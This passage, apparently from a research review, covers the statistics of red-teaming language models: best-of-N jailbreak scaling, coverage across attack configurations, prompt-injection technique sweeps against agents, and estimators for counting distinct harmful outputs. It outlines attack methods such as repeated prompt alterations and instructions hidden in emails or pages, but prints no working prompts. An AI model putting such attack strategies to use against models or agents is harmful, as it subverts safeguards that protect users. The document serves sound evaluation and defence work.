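where α and β set the shape of the curve. A request with risk p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying this by the Beta curve only raises the power of (1 − p), so the result is another Beta curve and the average over all requests has an exact form:

share unbroken = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α). The first bracket does not depend on N. Calling it a gives

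ASR(N) ≈ 1 − a · N^(−α)

In the simplest case, α and β are both 1, so every risk between 0 and 1 is equally common. The share of unbroken requests is then exactly 1/(N + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts.

After N attempts, most of the surviving requests have a risk below roughly 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with such low risks is roughly proportional to (1/N)^α, so the number of surviving requests shrinks as a power of N. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, and Feng and colleagues' formula becomes the one Hughes and colleagues fitted, with b equal to α.

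Two attacks can differ in α, so the one that does better with a single attempt may do worse with many. Feng and colleagues compared random alterations with attacks written by a specially trained model. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations had a lower ASR after one attempt but a higher one after 15. After 1,000 attempts, the random alterations had reached 93% and the trained attacker 75%. Testing each attack once would therefore have given the wrong ranking for an attacker who can make many attempts.

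### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the growth is not a true power law, because the exponent changes as N increases. Biroli finds that the logarithm of the risk roughly follows a bell curve across requests. The hardest requests, those with extremely low risk, are therefore rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the share of unbroken requests falls faster and faster as the search goes on. In measurements on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two alterations to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

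Biroli then tried to predict the results of 10,000 alterations from the first 100, using two Qwen models and 400 AdvBench requests. The bell-curve model's estimates of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 for one Qwen model and 2.0 for the other. The judge used for these figures called responses harmful too readily, but the bell-curve model was also the better predictor with a stricter judge. In most of the experiments, Biroli added random noise to the language model's numerical representation of the text instead of changing the text's spelling. A further check with spelling changes also supported the bell-curve model.

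This is good evidence against a fixed exponent, but only for models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues' estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show much less drift. The exponent for the share of unbroken requests is about 0.20 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000. The choice of curve often matters little for forecasting an ASR. If 1% of requests remain unbroken, a twofold error in that share changes the ASR by about one percentage point. The choice matters much more for estimating how many attempts it would take to break nearly every request.

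Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that injecting adversarial text into a prompt changes the success rate's growth from slow and polynomial to exponential. Biroli points out that a small benchmark can also produce an exponential curve. Once the attack has almost certainly succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve follows that last request. The chance that all N attempts at it fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In Biroli's data, the change to exponential growth came later when the benchmark contained more requests, as expected if this explanation is right.

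Schaeffer and colleagues give a similar reason for one exception in Hughes and colleagues' results, where the ASR of Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise. Neither explanation rules out Halder and colleagues' account, because Biroli did not test injected text.

### New wordings or more responses to each

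Best-of-N sampling normally takes one response to each alteration. Biroli also studied what happens when a tester takes several, which separates the luck of finding a risky wording from the luck of drawing a harmful response to it. Let N be the number of alterations and R the number of responses to each. If p is the risk of one particular alteration, then for a single request

chance of at least one success = 1 − [average over alterations of (1 − p)^R]^N

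Suppose one alteration in ten has a risk of 50% and the other nine have none. The table shows how the chance of success changes with the way a tester divides 100 attempts.

| Alterations (N) | Responses to each (R) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% |

If every alteration had a 5% risk instead, the average risk would be the same, but the chance of success would be 99.4% in all three rows. Sampling several responses per alteration can therefore show whether a model's failures are concentrated on a few wordings or spread over many.

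To describe real models, Biroli treats the risk of an alteration as e^(−s − h/T), where T is the temperature, s is the request's resistance, and h is an additional resistance drawn at random for each alteration. Five numbers describe how s and the typical size of h vary across requests. Using only these five numbers reproduced the measured success rates for different combinations of N and R almost as well as fitting each request separately, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points compared with 3.4.

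The fitted numbers suggest that models with similar failure rates can fail in different ways. Biroli had adjusted the strength of the noise to keep the models' failure rates within a similar range. For a typical request, the average risk per response is about 5% for Gemma-2-9B and 6% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the highest possible risk under any alteration is about 7% for Gemma and 63% for Llama. So Gemma produced harmful responses at a low rate under nearly all alterations, whereas Llama produced them often under a few and rarely under the rest. These numbers come from the judge that flags responses too readily, so the contrast between the models is more trustworthy than the percentages.

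### What a search loses by stopping at the first success

A best-of-N search stops when it finds a harmful response, so it records at most one per request. In Hughes and colleagues' main experiment, 124 requests succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave 124 confirmed harmful responses. We can't tell from these whether further successes on the same request would have produced different answers.

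Stopping at the first success is reasonable for testing whether an attacker who needs one harmful answer can get it, but it gives a poor estimate even of how often the model fails. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but in 95% of searches it comes anywhere from about the 25th attempt to the 3,700th. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of attempts needed for the same request often varied by orders of magnitude. The search also ends if an output is wrongly judged harmful. When a person later corrects that verdict, the request counts as unbroken even though the next attempt might have succeeded.

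Stopping at the first success can also distort estimates for smaller budgets. Hughes and colleagues calculated these estimates by randomly drawing attempts from each request's record. If a request first succeeded on attempt 1,000, its record contains 999 failures and one success, and a random draw of 100 attempts includes that success 10% of the time. The request therefore raises the estimated ASR for 100 attempts, even though its first 100 attempts all failed. Requests that did succeed within 100 attempts still count in full, so nothing offsets this increase.

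For a request with a true risk of 0.1% per attempt, this procedure estimates, on average, about a 28% chance of success within 100 attempts, when the correct figure is 9.5%. The 41% estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 100 attempts is therefore probably too high, and the early part of the curves used to fit the power law may be too. The 78% figure after 10,000 attempts is unaffected because it uses the complete records. The exact formula given earlier avoids the problem if the tester makes a fixed number of attempts at every request without stopping early.

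To count distinct harmful outputs, a tester has to continue past the first success and save the responses as well as the verdicts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, collecting 20 takes 20,000 attempts on average. The tester can reduce this number by resending an altered prompt that has already succeeded. If that prompt works 30% of the time, collecting 20 harmful responses takes about 67 attempts.

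Experiments have already generated material of this kind. Hughes and colleagues sent each of their successful alterations 100 more times to test its reliability. At an average success rate of 46%, the 124 alterations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have produced roughly 5,700 harmful responses. Biroli collected 12 million responses from each of two models, with 300 responses to each of 100 alterations of 400 requests. Both analyses measured how often the models failed but did not compare the content of the harmful responses.

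If a tester resends only one successful alteration, however, the responses all come from a single wording, and another wording might lead the model to different kinds of harmful answer. The tester could therefore miss much of the variety they want to count. Resending several successful alterations of the same request would reduce this risk and show whether each new wording still adds new kinds of output.

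## How many different attack routes work against the same model?

A developer who blocks one jailbreak needs to know how many others still work. The number a tester finds depends on which attack routes they try and how many attempts they make with each.

Many jailbreak methods have settings that the attacker must choose, such as a prompt template, and each combination of settings is a configuration. Papers often report only the ASR of the best one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* recommends reporting union coverage alongside it, together with a measure of variant sensitivity:

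union coverage = requests that at least one configuration breaks / all requests

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Variant sensitivity is 0 when every configuration does equally well, and it approaches 1 when one does far better than the rest. In this invented example, testers try three routes on five requests:

| Request | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Harmful | Harmful | Refused |
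| Malware | Harmful | Refused | Refused |
| Forged reference | Harmful | Refused | Refused |
| Fake charity appeal | Refused | Harmful | Refused |
| Threatening letter | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| **ASR** | **60%** | **40%** | **0%** |

Route A has the highest attack success rate (ASR), at 60%. Union coverage is 80% because Route B breaks the charity appeal, which Route A doesn't. The mean ASR is 33.3%, so variant sensitivity is (60 − 33.3) / 60, or 0.44.

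Maple and colleagues calculated both measures for two attack families, PAIR and bijection learning, using 100 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's own classifier as judge.

| Attack | Model | Best single configuration | Union coverage | Configurations in the union | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 3 | 0.43 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 3 | 0.31 |
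| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | 36 | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 36 | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 36 | 0.84 |

The PAIR tests used three templates at three search depths, for a total of nine configurations. The union figures cover the three templates at the greatest depth, while variant sensitivity uses all nine configurations.

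In every row, union coverage exceeds the best ASR by at least 18 percentage points. Maple and colleagues conclude that the configurations break different requests, and that a developer who looks only at the best configuration will miss many of the requests at risk.

### More routes or just more attempts?

The bijection experiment produced 3,600 responses per model, one for each pairing of a request with one of the 36 configurations. The best ASR therefore describes an attacker who makes one attempt per request, while union coverage describes one who makes 36. Some of the gap between the two would appear even if the attacker had repeated a single configuration 36 times and got different responses by chance.

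The PAIR results on Mistral-7B can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an attacker had run the best template three times instead of each of the three templates once. If 69% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the ASR would have stayed at 69%. If every request had a 69% chance of succeeding on each run, the ASR would have risen to 1 − 0.31³, or 97%. The three templates together succeeded on 88% of the requests, which is between these extremes, so repeating the best template could have done worse than using all three, equally well, or better.

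The overlap between templates gives little sign that each works on its own distinct set of requests. At the greatest depth, the three templates had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%. If they succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%, of requests. The actual figure is 5 points lower, probably because some requests were easier than others for all three templates.

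An equal-budget control would show whether variety helps beyond the number of attempts. The tester would make 36 attempts at each request with the best configuration, and compare the result with making one attempt with each of the 36 configurations. If the mixed set succeeded on more requests, the difference would be due to variety. The tester should choose the best configuration on a separate set of requests, because the highest score among 36 is probably due partly to luck. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a best ASR, like a union, generally rises with the number of options tested.

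Maple and colleagues did not run this control, but Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar one for decoding settings. An earlier study had drawn eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses under every setting, so they could compare using many settings with sampling repeatedly from one. They attribute the higher ASR to repeated sampling at high-randomness settings rather than to the settings themselves.

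They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at temperature 2, and got at least one harmful response to 83% of them. Another group, also using about 50 attempts on the same model, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and less than 60% for most of the others. The two groups used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but plain repetition seems to have matched or beaten most of the jailbreaks.

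However, decoding settings don't change the request. Best-of-N sampling does, and it succeeds on far more requests than plain repetition. So part of the gap that Maple and colleagues found may well come from variety, but we don't know how much.

One attempt per route is also too few to establish which routes work. A route that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing on a single attempt. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran each of 384 attacks 50 times against an application built on GPT-4o. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group worked fairly often. The same 19,200 attempts could have tested 19,200 different attacks once each. A tester with a fixed number of attempts has to choose between trying more routes and measuring each one more precisely.

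### What useless variants do to the measures

Route C in the invented example never works. Removing it would raise the mean ASR to 50% and lower variant sensitivity from 0.44 to 0.17, but the best ASR, the union coverage and the model's actual vulnerability would stay the same.

The real data show the same effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations broke no requests. Leaving them out lowers variant sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.52 but doesn't change the best ASR (17%) or union coverage (43%). A high sensitivity may therefore mean that the best ASR is unrepresentative of reasonable settings, or only that the tester included many bad ones. For the same reason, we can learn little about the two attacks from the difference between 0.84 for bijection learning and 0.43 for PAIR.

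Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list every configuration they tested, so readers can check for this problem. Union coverage is the more robust of the two measures because useless variants can't change it. But near-duplicates can raise it, since each gives the attacker another attempt.

### Counting against a fixed list

Near-duplicates matter less if the tester first divides the possible attacks into categories and counts the categories that work. Two configurations that differ only in a minor setting then fall into the same category, or cell, and count once:

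coverage = cells with at least one success / all cells

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with six categories of failure. The search found 47 failures in an open model from OpenAI, with at least one in every category, which gives a coverage of 100%. Six failures, one in each category, would have given the same result, so such a short list of categories can't distinguish a model with a few weaknesses from one with many. The formula also has the same limitations as ASR, because it is the ASR formula with cells in place of requests.

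Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a finer division. They crossed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play, to make a grid of 100 cells. At each step, a language model adapts an existing prompt to fit a different cell. The new prompt replaces the one already there if a judge finds that it draws a more unsafe response. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B, and about the same share worked against Llama 3 8B. Because each cell holds one prompt, this figure measures coverage, the share of cells with a working attack, although the paper calls it an attack success rate (ASR).

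A full grid doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues' software discarded any new prompt that was too similar to the one it came from. When they removed this filter, the share of working prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The wording overlapped more because the search reused highly effective prompts in several cells. The software also filed each prompt under the style it had requested, without a classifier to confirm that the prompt had that style. *RainbowPlus* (2025) later kept every prompt that met its standards for effectiveness and variety, instead of one per cell, which gives a tester more prompts for checking what a cell contains.

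### Technique coverage for prompt injection

The most careful use of coverage so far concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) measure how many techniques for writing such instructions succeed against a model. The techniques come from their taxonomy in *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), which groups 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching languages, into six classes and divides each technique into more specific sub-techniques.

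One experiment compared two attack strategies on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, using about 950 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. The first strategy started from a single proven attack and kept rewriting it. The second tried an attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques, then reworked those that failed. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, the first strategy succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the second succeeded in 42.9% using 31.

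With equal budgets, the sweep found more routes than rewriting but broke fewer scenarios. Together, the two strategies broke 70.6% of scenarios, compared with 68.2% for rewriting alone with a slightly larger budget of 601 attempts, so the sweep's extra techniques added very little. That result depends on having a strong attack to start from. On a second benchmark of 41 scenarios, the same starting attack broke none unmodified, and rewriting it broke 12, compared with 14 for the sweep.

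Damianakis and Psounis also compared their system, AutoPI, with three rival attack systems. The best of these, PIMiner, covered 22 techniques, while AutoPI's sweep covered 31. Such a comparison is suspect for two reasons, and they tested both.

A system with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so Damianakis and Psounis compared random samples of 98 successes from each system. In these samples, AutoPI's sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner covered 20.4, which cut AutoPI's lead from nine techniques to about 2.5. Much of the original lead probably came from techniques that worked only a few times.

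The other problem is circularity, since AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that measures its coverage. To reduce it, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the successful attacks from their text alone, with no information about which system wrote them or which technique they were meant to use. Only 78% of the labeled successes from the sweep's first pass contained the technique that AutoPI had specified, which suggests that Samvelyan and colleagues' unchecked style labels may often have been wrong too.

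They also compared the attacks without using the taxonomy, by converting each text to a list of numbers with a language model and measuring the distances between them. With one model, the average distance was 0.47 for AutoPI's sweep and 0.45 for PIMiner. With another, PIMiner had the higher average. AutoPI had the higher average with both models only on scenarios that the original starting attack could not break. AutoPI seems to find more varied attacks on those harder scenarios, but its overall lead of 31 to 22 exaggerates the difference.

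The number of techniques a set of attacks covers also depends on how many technique labels each attack receives. On the smaller benchmark, PIMiner's attacks combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's combined fewer than two, so samples of eight successful attacks covered an average of 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI.

### What the number of routes tells a defender

A developer can use coverage to see whether a defence blocks whole kinds of attack or only makes attacks succeed less often. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct combinations of the harmful consequence, the injection method and the place where the attacker hides the instruction. Without a defence, 52.4% of attempts on AgentDojo succeeded, and 96 combinations worked. The defence PI-Guard lowered the per-attempt success rate to 42.0%, while another, MELON, lowered it only to 51.0%. But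 Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the combinations, 18.8% compared with 12.5%. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

Blocking known routes can also look more effective than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from their grids, then tested it on 300 others that the same search had produced. The share that succeeded fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search on the retrained model, the search filled 39% of the grid with working prompts. Although the training made the model much safer, testing it on a fixed set of attacks greatly overstated the improvement.

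The number of routes that work is a poor measure of how varied the harmful outputs are, because different routes can lead to the same kind of output and a single route can lead to several kinds. In AgentDojo, for instance, each scenario fixes the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send a colleague a phishing link. Dozens of techniques could succeed in that scenario and all have the same result.

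Results from He and colleagues show that variety in injection methods and variety in harmful consequences can differ in practice. They ran their search with four attacker models and measured how evenly the successes were spread, from 0 (all in one category) to 1 (equally common in every category). The four scores were between 0.77 and 0.79 for injection methods, but ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 for harmful consequences.

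## How can distinct harmful outputs be counted?

Every count of distinct outputs depends on a rule for deciding when two responses are the same. Harmless recipes show how much the rule matters. Suppose a model answers the same request for an egg recipe five times:

1. Fry two eggs for breakfast.
2. For breakfast, fry a pair of eggs.
3. Boil two eggs for breakfast.
4. Poach two eggs for breakfast.
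5. Boil two eggs for a picnic.

The model has given five recipes if every new wording counts as a new recipe, three if only the cooking method matters, and two if only the purpose of the meal matters. If both method and purpose matter, it has given four.

Suppose testers have collected twenty harmful responses to a phishing request. Twelve of the emails appear to come from a bank, four from a delivery company, two from an employer, one from a charity and one from a tax office. Sorting the emails by supposed sender gives five classes. If the charity and tax office emails request money and the other eighteen request a password, sorting by what is requested gives two classes. Sorting by exact wording gives twenty.

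The right counting rule depends on what the count is for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for a developer to decide whether a failure is new. The developer can use a fixed list of categories, measure how similar the failure is to earlier ones, or check whether existing fixes would have prevented it. Under the last rule, twenty emails count as one failure if a single filter would stop them all.

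Measuring what an attacker gains requires a different rule. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the variety of answers to harmless requests, treats two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, a story retold with new character names does not count as a new story.

Even with a rule in place, "more varied" can mean several things. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over the kinds) and disparity (how unlike one another the kinds are). The twenty emails have a variety of five but poor balance, since more than half pose as a bank. Only variety is a count, and most measures in use mix it with the other two.

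### Shared wording

The simplest measures look only at words. Distinct-n is the share of n-word sequences that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

Recipes 1 and 2 together contain ten two-word sequences, nine of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.9. Recipes 1 and 3 together contain eight, five of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.63. By this measure, rewording a recipe adds more variety than changing the cooking method. Distinct-n also tends to fall as responses get longer, because long texts repeat common phrases.

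Self-BLEU compares each response with all the others. BLEU, which researchers devised for grading machine translations, is roughly the share of a text's short word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each response in turn, uses the rest as references and averages the results. A high value means a lot of shared wording, so Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, subtract it from 1 to get a measure of variety for harmful text:

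1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all other responses)

Measuring text overlap works well for spotting templates and copied passages. But if a model paraphrases one phishing email twenty times, the paraphrases can be counted as twenty different emails. The measured overlap also depends on sample size, because each added response is one more text that the others can overlap with.

### Distances between embeddings

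Damianakis and Psounis compared attacks by having language models turn each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings, so paraphrases end up close together even if they share few words. The most common measure built on embeddings is the average distance between all pairs of responses:

average distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs

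*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) uses this formula to pick varied responses from a larger pool.

However, average distance doesn't count the kinds of response, and adding new kinds that fall between the extremes can lower it. Suppose the embeddings all lie on a line of length 1. Two responses at opposite ends have an average distance of 1. Fifty responses spaced evenly along the line have an average distance of only 0.35, although they may be fifty different kinds. Replacing them with two clumps of 25 identical responses, one at each end, raises the average to 0.51.

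Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on simulated data and on sentences from Wikipedia. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed only in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to only one of these properties. Average distance did well on the simulated data, but on real sentences its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The results also depended on the embedding model. Average distance tracked the number of topics reasonably well with one model and poorly with another of similar size.

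For the number of kinds, Su and colleagues recommend two other measures: the average distance from each response to its nearest neighbour, and the total length of the shortest network that connects all the responses. Suppose the distance between two of the twenty emails is 0 if they have the same supposed sender and 1 otherwise. The shortest network then has a length of 4, one less than the number of kinds. The nearest-neighbour average is 0.1, because every email except the charity and tax ones has another of its kind at distance 0. If the model produced a second copy of each of those two, the average would drop to 0, although there would still be five kinds.

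Distances between real embeddings are never this clean. Each paraphrase lies slightly apart from the last, so it adds a little to the network, and many paraphrases together can add as much as a new kind of output.

### Topics and classes

Clustering software can turn embeddings into something countable by grouping nearby responses into topics. Ma and colleagues use the result to calculate topic coverage:

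topic coverage = topics in which the model has at least one response / all topics found

This has the same form as the coverage of attack categories and shares some of its limits. The software's settings determine how many topics it finds, and the total leaves out any kind of output that no model produced. Topics also describe what a text is about, which may not be what matters. For example, two emails about a bank account can share a topic even if they deceive the reader in different ways.

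Ma and colleagues average topic coverage, self-BLEU and a nearest-neighbour distance into one diversity score. They first rescale each measure so that the lowest result in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest 1. Adding a model to the comparison can therefore change the other models' scores. The three measures correlate with one another only moderately, at 0.47 to 0.51, so two models could have the same score but quite different results on the individual measures.

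Zhang and colleagues count classes directly. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand as equivalent or not, and used 1,000 to train a classifier. Software then takes a model's responses one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing class. The response joins the first class where the classifier finds a match, and starts a new class if none matches. Zhang and colleagues call the number of classes after k responses distinct_k. For the twenty emails sorted by sender, distinct_20 would be 5 if the classifier made no mistakes.

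The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 pairs that Zhang and colleagues had held back. A pairwise error rate of around 20% can make uniform models look more varied than they are and varied models look more uniform. If the classifier wrongly separates equivalent responses 20% of the time, with independent errors, twenty responses of a single kind would produce about 2.4 classes on average. Suppose it also wrongly matches different responses 20% of the time, and a model that has already shown eight kinds produces a ninth. The new response would be counted as a new kind only if it avoided a false match with each of the eight existing classes, which has a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%. The real distortion is probably smaller, at least for near-copies, which should be easier to match than the average test pair.

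The order of the responses can also affect the count. A judge might treat a recipe for an eight-minute egg as equivalent to both a six-minute and a ten-minute recipe, but find the six-minute and ten-minute recipes different. There are then two classes if the six-minute and ten-minute recipes come first, but there may be only one if the eight-minute recipe does.

A tester without labelled pairs can instead ask a general language model to compare outputs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a prompt for checking whether the second of two responses would give a reader substantially new or different information. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter rule, under which two texts belong together only if each implies the other. This rule suits instructions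 less well than short factual answers, because a brief version doesn't imply the details of a longer one, so the two would count as different even if they describe the same method.

### Effective numbers

A plain count gives a class with one email the same weight as a class with twelve. Ecologists often use an effective number instead, which is the number of equally common classes that would be as diverse as the sample. If pᵢ is the share of responses in class i, the Hill number of order q is

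D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q sets how much weight common classes get. At q = 0 every class counts equally, so the result is the plain count. At q = 2 the formula becomes 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ², known as the inverse Simpson index. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The twenty emails fall into five kinds, with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy of these shares is 1.158, and its exponential is 3.2. The squared shares add up to 0.415, so the inverse Simpson index is 2.4. By these two measures, the emails are only as diverse as two or three equally common kinds.

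An effective number is less sensitive than a plain count to one odd response, but for the same reason it reflects rare kinds of output only weakly. Removing the charity and tax emails would lower the plain count from 5 to 3 but the inverse Simpson index only from 2.4 to 2.0. An effective number is the wrong summary when the most dangerous kind of output is rare.

Hill numbers also need someone to sort the responses into classes first, and they take no account of how alike two classes are. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced an effective number that needs only a similarity for each pair of responses. Let K be the table of all pairwise similarities, with 1 for identical responses and 0 for completely unlike ones. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

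Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If similarity is always 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the nonzero eigenvalues are the class shares. The Vendi score of the twenty emails would be 3.2, the same as the exponential of the entropy. Partial similarities give values in between, so two responses with a similarity of 0.5 have a score of 1.75. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to Hill numbers of other orders.

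The drawback of the Vendi score is that small differences between responses add up. A hundred paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair have a score of 2.2, which is higher than the score of 2 for two completely unlike responses. The score therefore depends on the sample size and on how similar the embedding model rates paraphrases. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes the score of a finite sample from the score of the distribution it was drawn from.

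### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

All these measures describe responses already collected. Testers also want to know how many kinds of harmful output a larger sample would reveal, and ecologists have faced the same question about species since the 1940s. Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and wondered how many new species he would find in another two. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts, Fisher, Corbet and Williams showed that the number of rarely caught species gives information about those not yet caught. Efron and Thisted later applied the idea to the words Shakespeare knew but never used.

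Alan Turing developed a related method while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let f₁ be the number of classes that appear exactly once in a sample of n responses. The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next response belongs to an unseen class ≈ f₁ / n

Two classes appear only once among the twenty emails, so the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) notes that Turing gave Good a simple justification that Good later forgot. One way to see why the estimate works is to set aside each email in turn and check whether its class appears among the other nineteen. Only the charity and tax emails would belong to a new class.

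The 10% applies to the next harmful response, not the next attempt. If the twenty emails came from 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is about 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

The estimate also doesn't give the number of unseen kinds, because the missing 10% might be one kind or a hundred rare ones. In an example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the observed meanings account for 79% of a model's answers, and 21 unseen meanings, each with a probability of 1%, make up the rest.

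To estimate the number of kinds, ecologists use Chao1. Let S be the number of classes observed and f₂ the number that appear exactly twice. The simple form is

Chao1 = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

For the twenty emails, this is 5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 7, so it suggests that two kinds remain unseen.

The formula comes from assuming that all the rare classes are equally common. Suppose there are R of them, and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. By the Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of rare classes that appear zero, one and two times are

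f₀ = R·e^(−λ), f₁ = R·λ·e^(−λ), f₂ = R·(λ²/2)·e^(−λ)

Dividing f₁² by 2f₂ gives R·e^(−λ), which is f₀, the number of unseen classes. If some rare classes are much rarer than others, more of them will be missing than the formula gives. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound on the expected total, and the true number of classes may be much higher.

With only twenty responses, a single change in classification can also alter the estimate a lot. If a judge decided that the two employer emails were different kinds, the class sizes would be 12, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. With no class of two, Chao1 becomes S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which gives 12 instead of 7. Other versions of Chao1 give lower estimates for the original classes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 5.5.

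The rule of sameness makes an even larger difference:

| How testers sort the twenty emails | Class sizes | Observed classes | Good–Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what they ask for | 18, 2 | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| By supposed sender | 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 10% | 7 |
| By exact wording | 20 classes of one | 20 | 100% | 210 |

The same responses can suggest that the testers have seen all, most, or almost none of the distinct harmful outputs, depending on what counts as distinct. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, describes finding a convincing equivalent of a species as a crucial step in using the method outside ecology.

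### From software testing to language models

Software testers have used these estimators for years. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to find crashes and security holes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. Depending on what the tester is looking for, a species might be a path through the code or a place where the program crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if a fuzzer has found no errors, any remaining error must belong to an unseen species. The Good–Turing estimator therefore estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

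The same framework predicts what further testing will bring. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen species, the expected number of species after m more inputs is

S + f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n·f₀ + f₁))^m]

Using Chao1's estimate of two unseen kinds (f₀ = 2), we would expect another twenty phishing emails to include about 1.2 new kinds. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size.

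Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate. In another demonstration, on an image library, forecasts of how much of the code the fuzzer would reach were mostly within one percentage point. But a forecast made after ten minutes missed a jump of 12 percentage points in the next five minutes. The fuzzer adapts to its discoveries, and one discovery had opened up a large part of the program.

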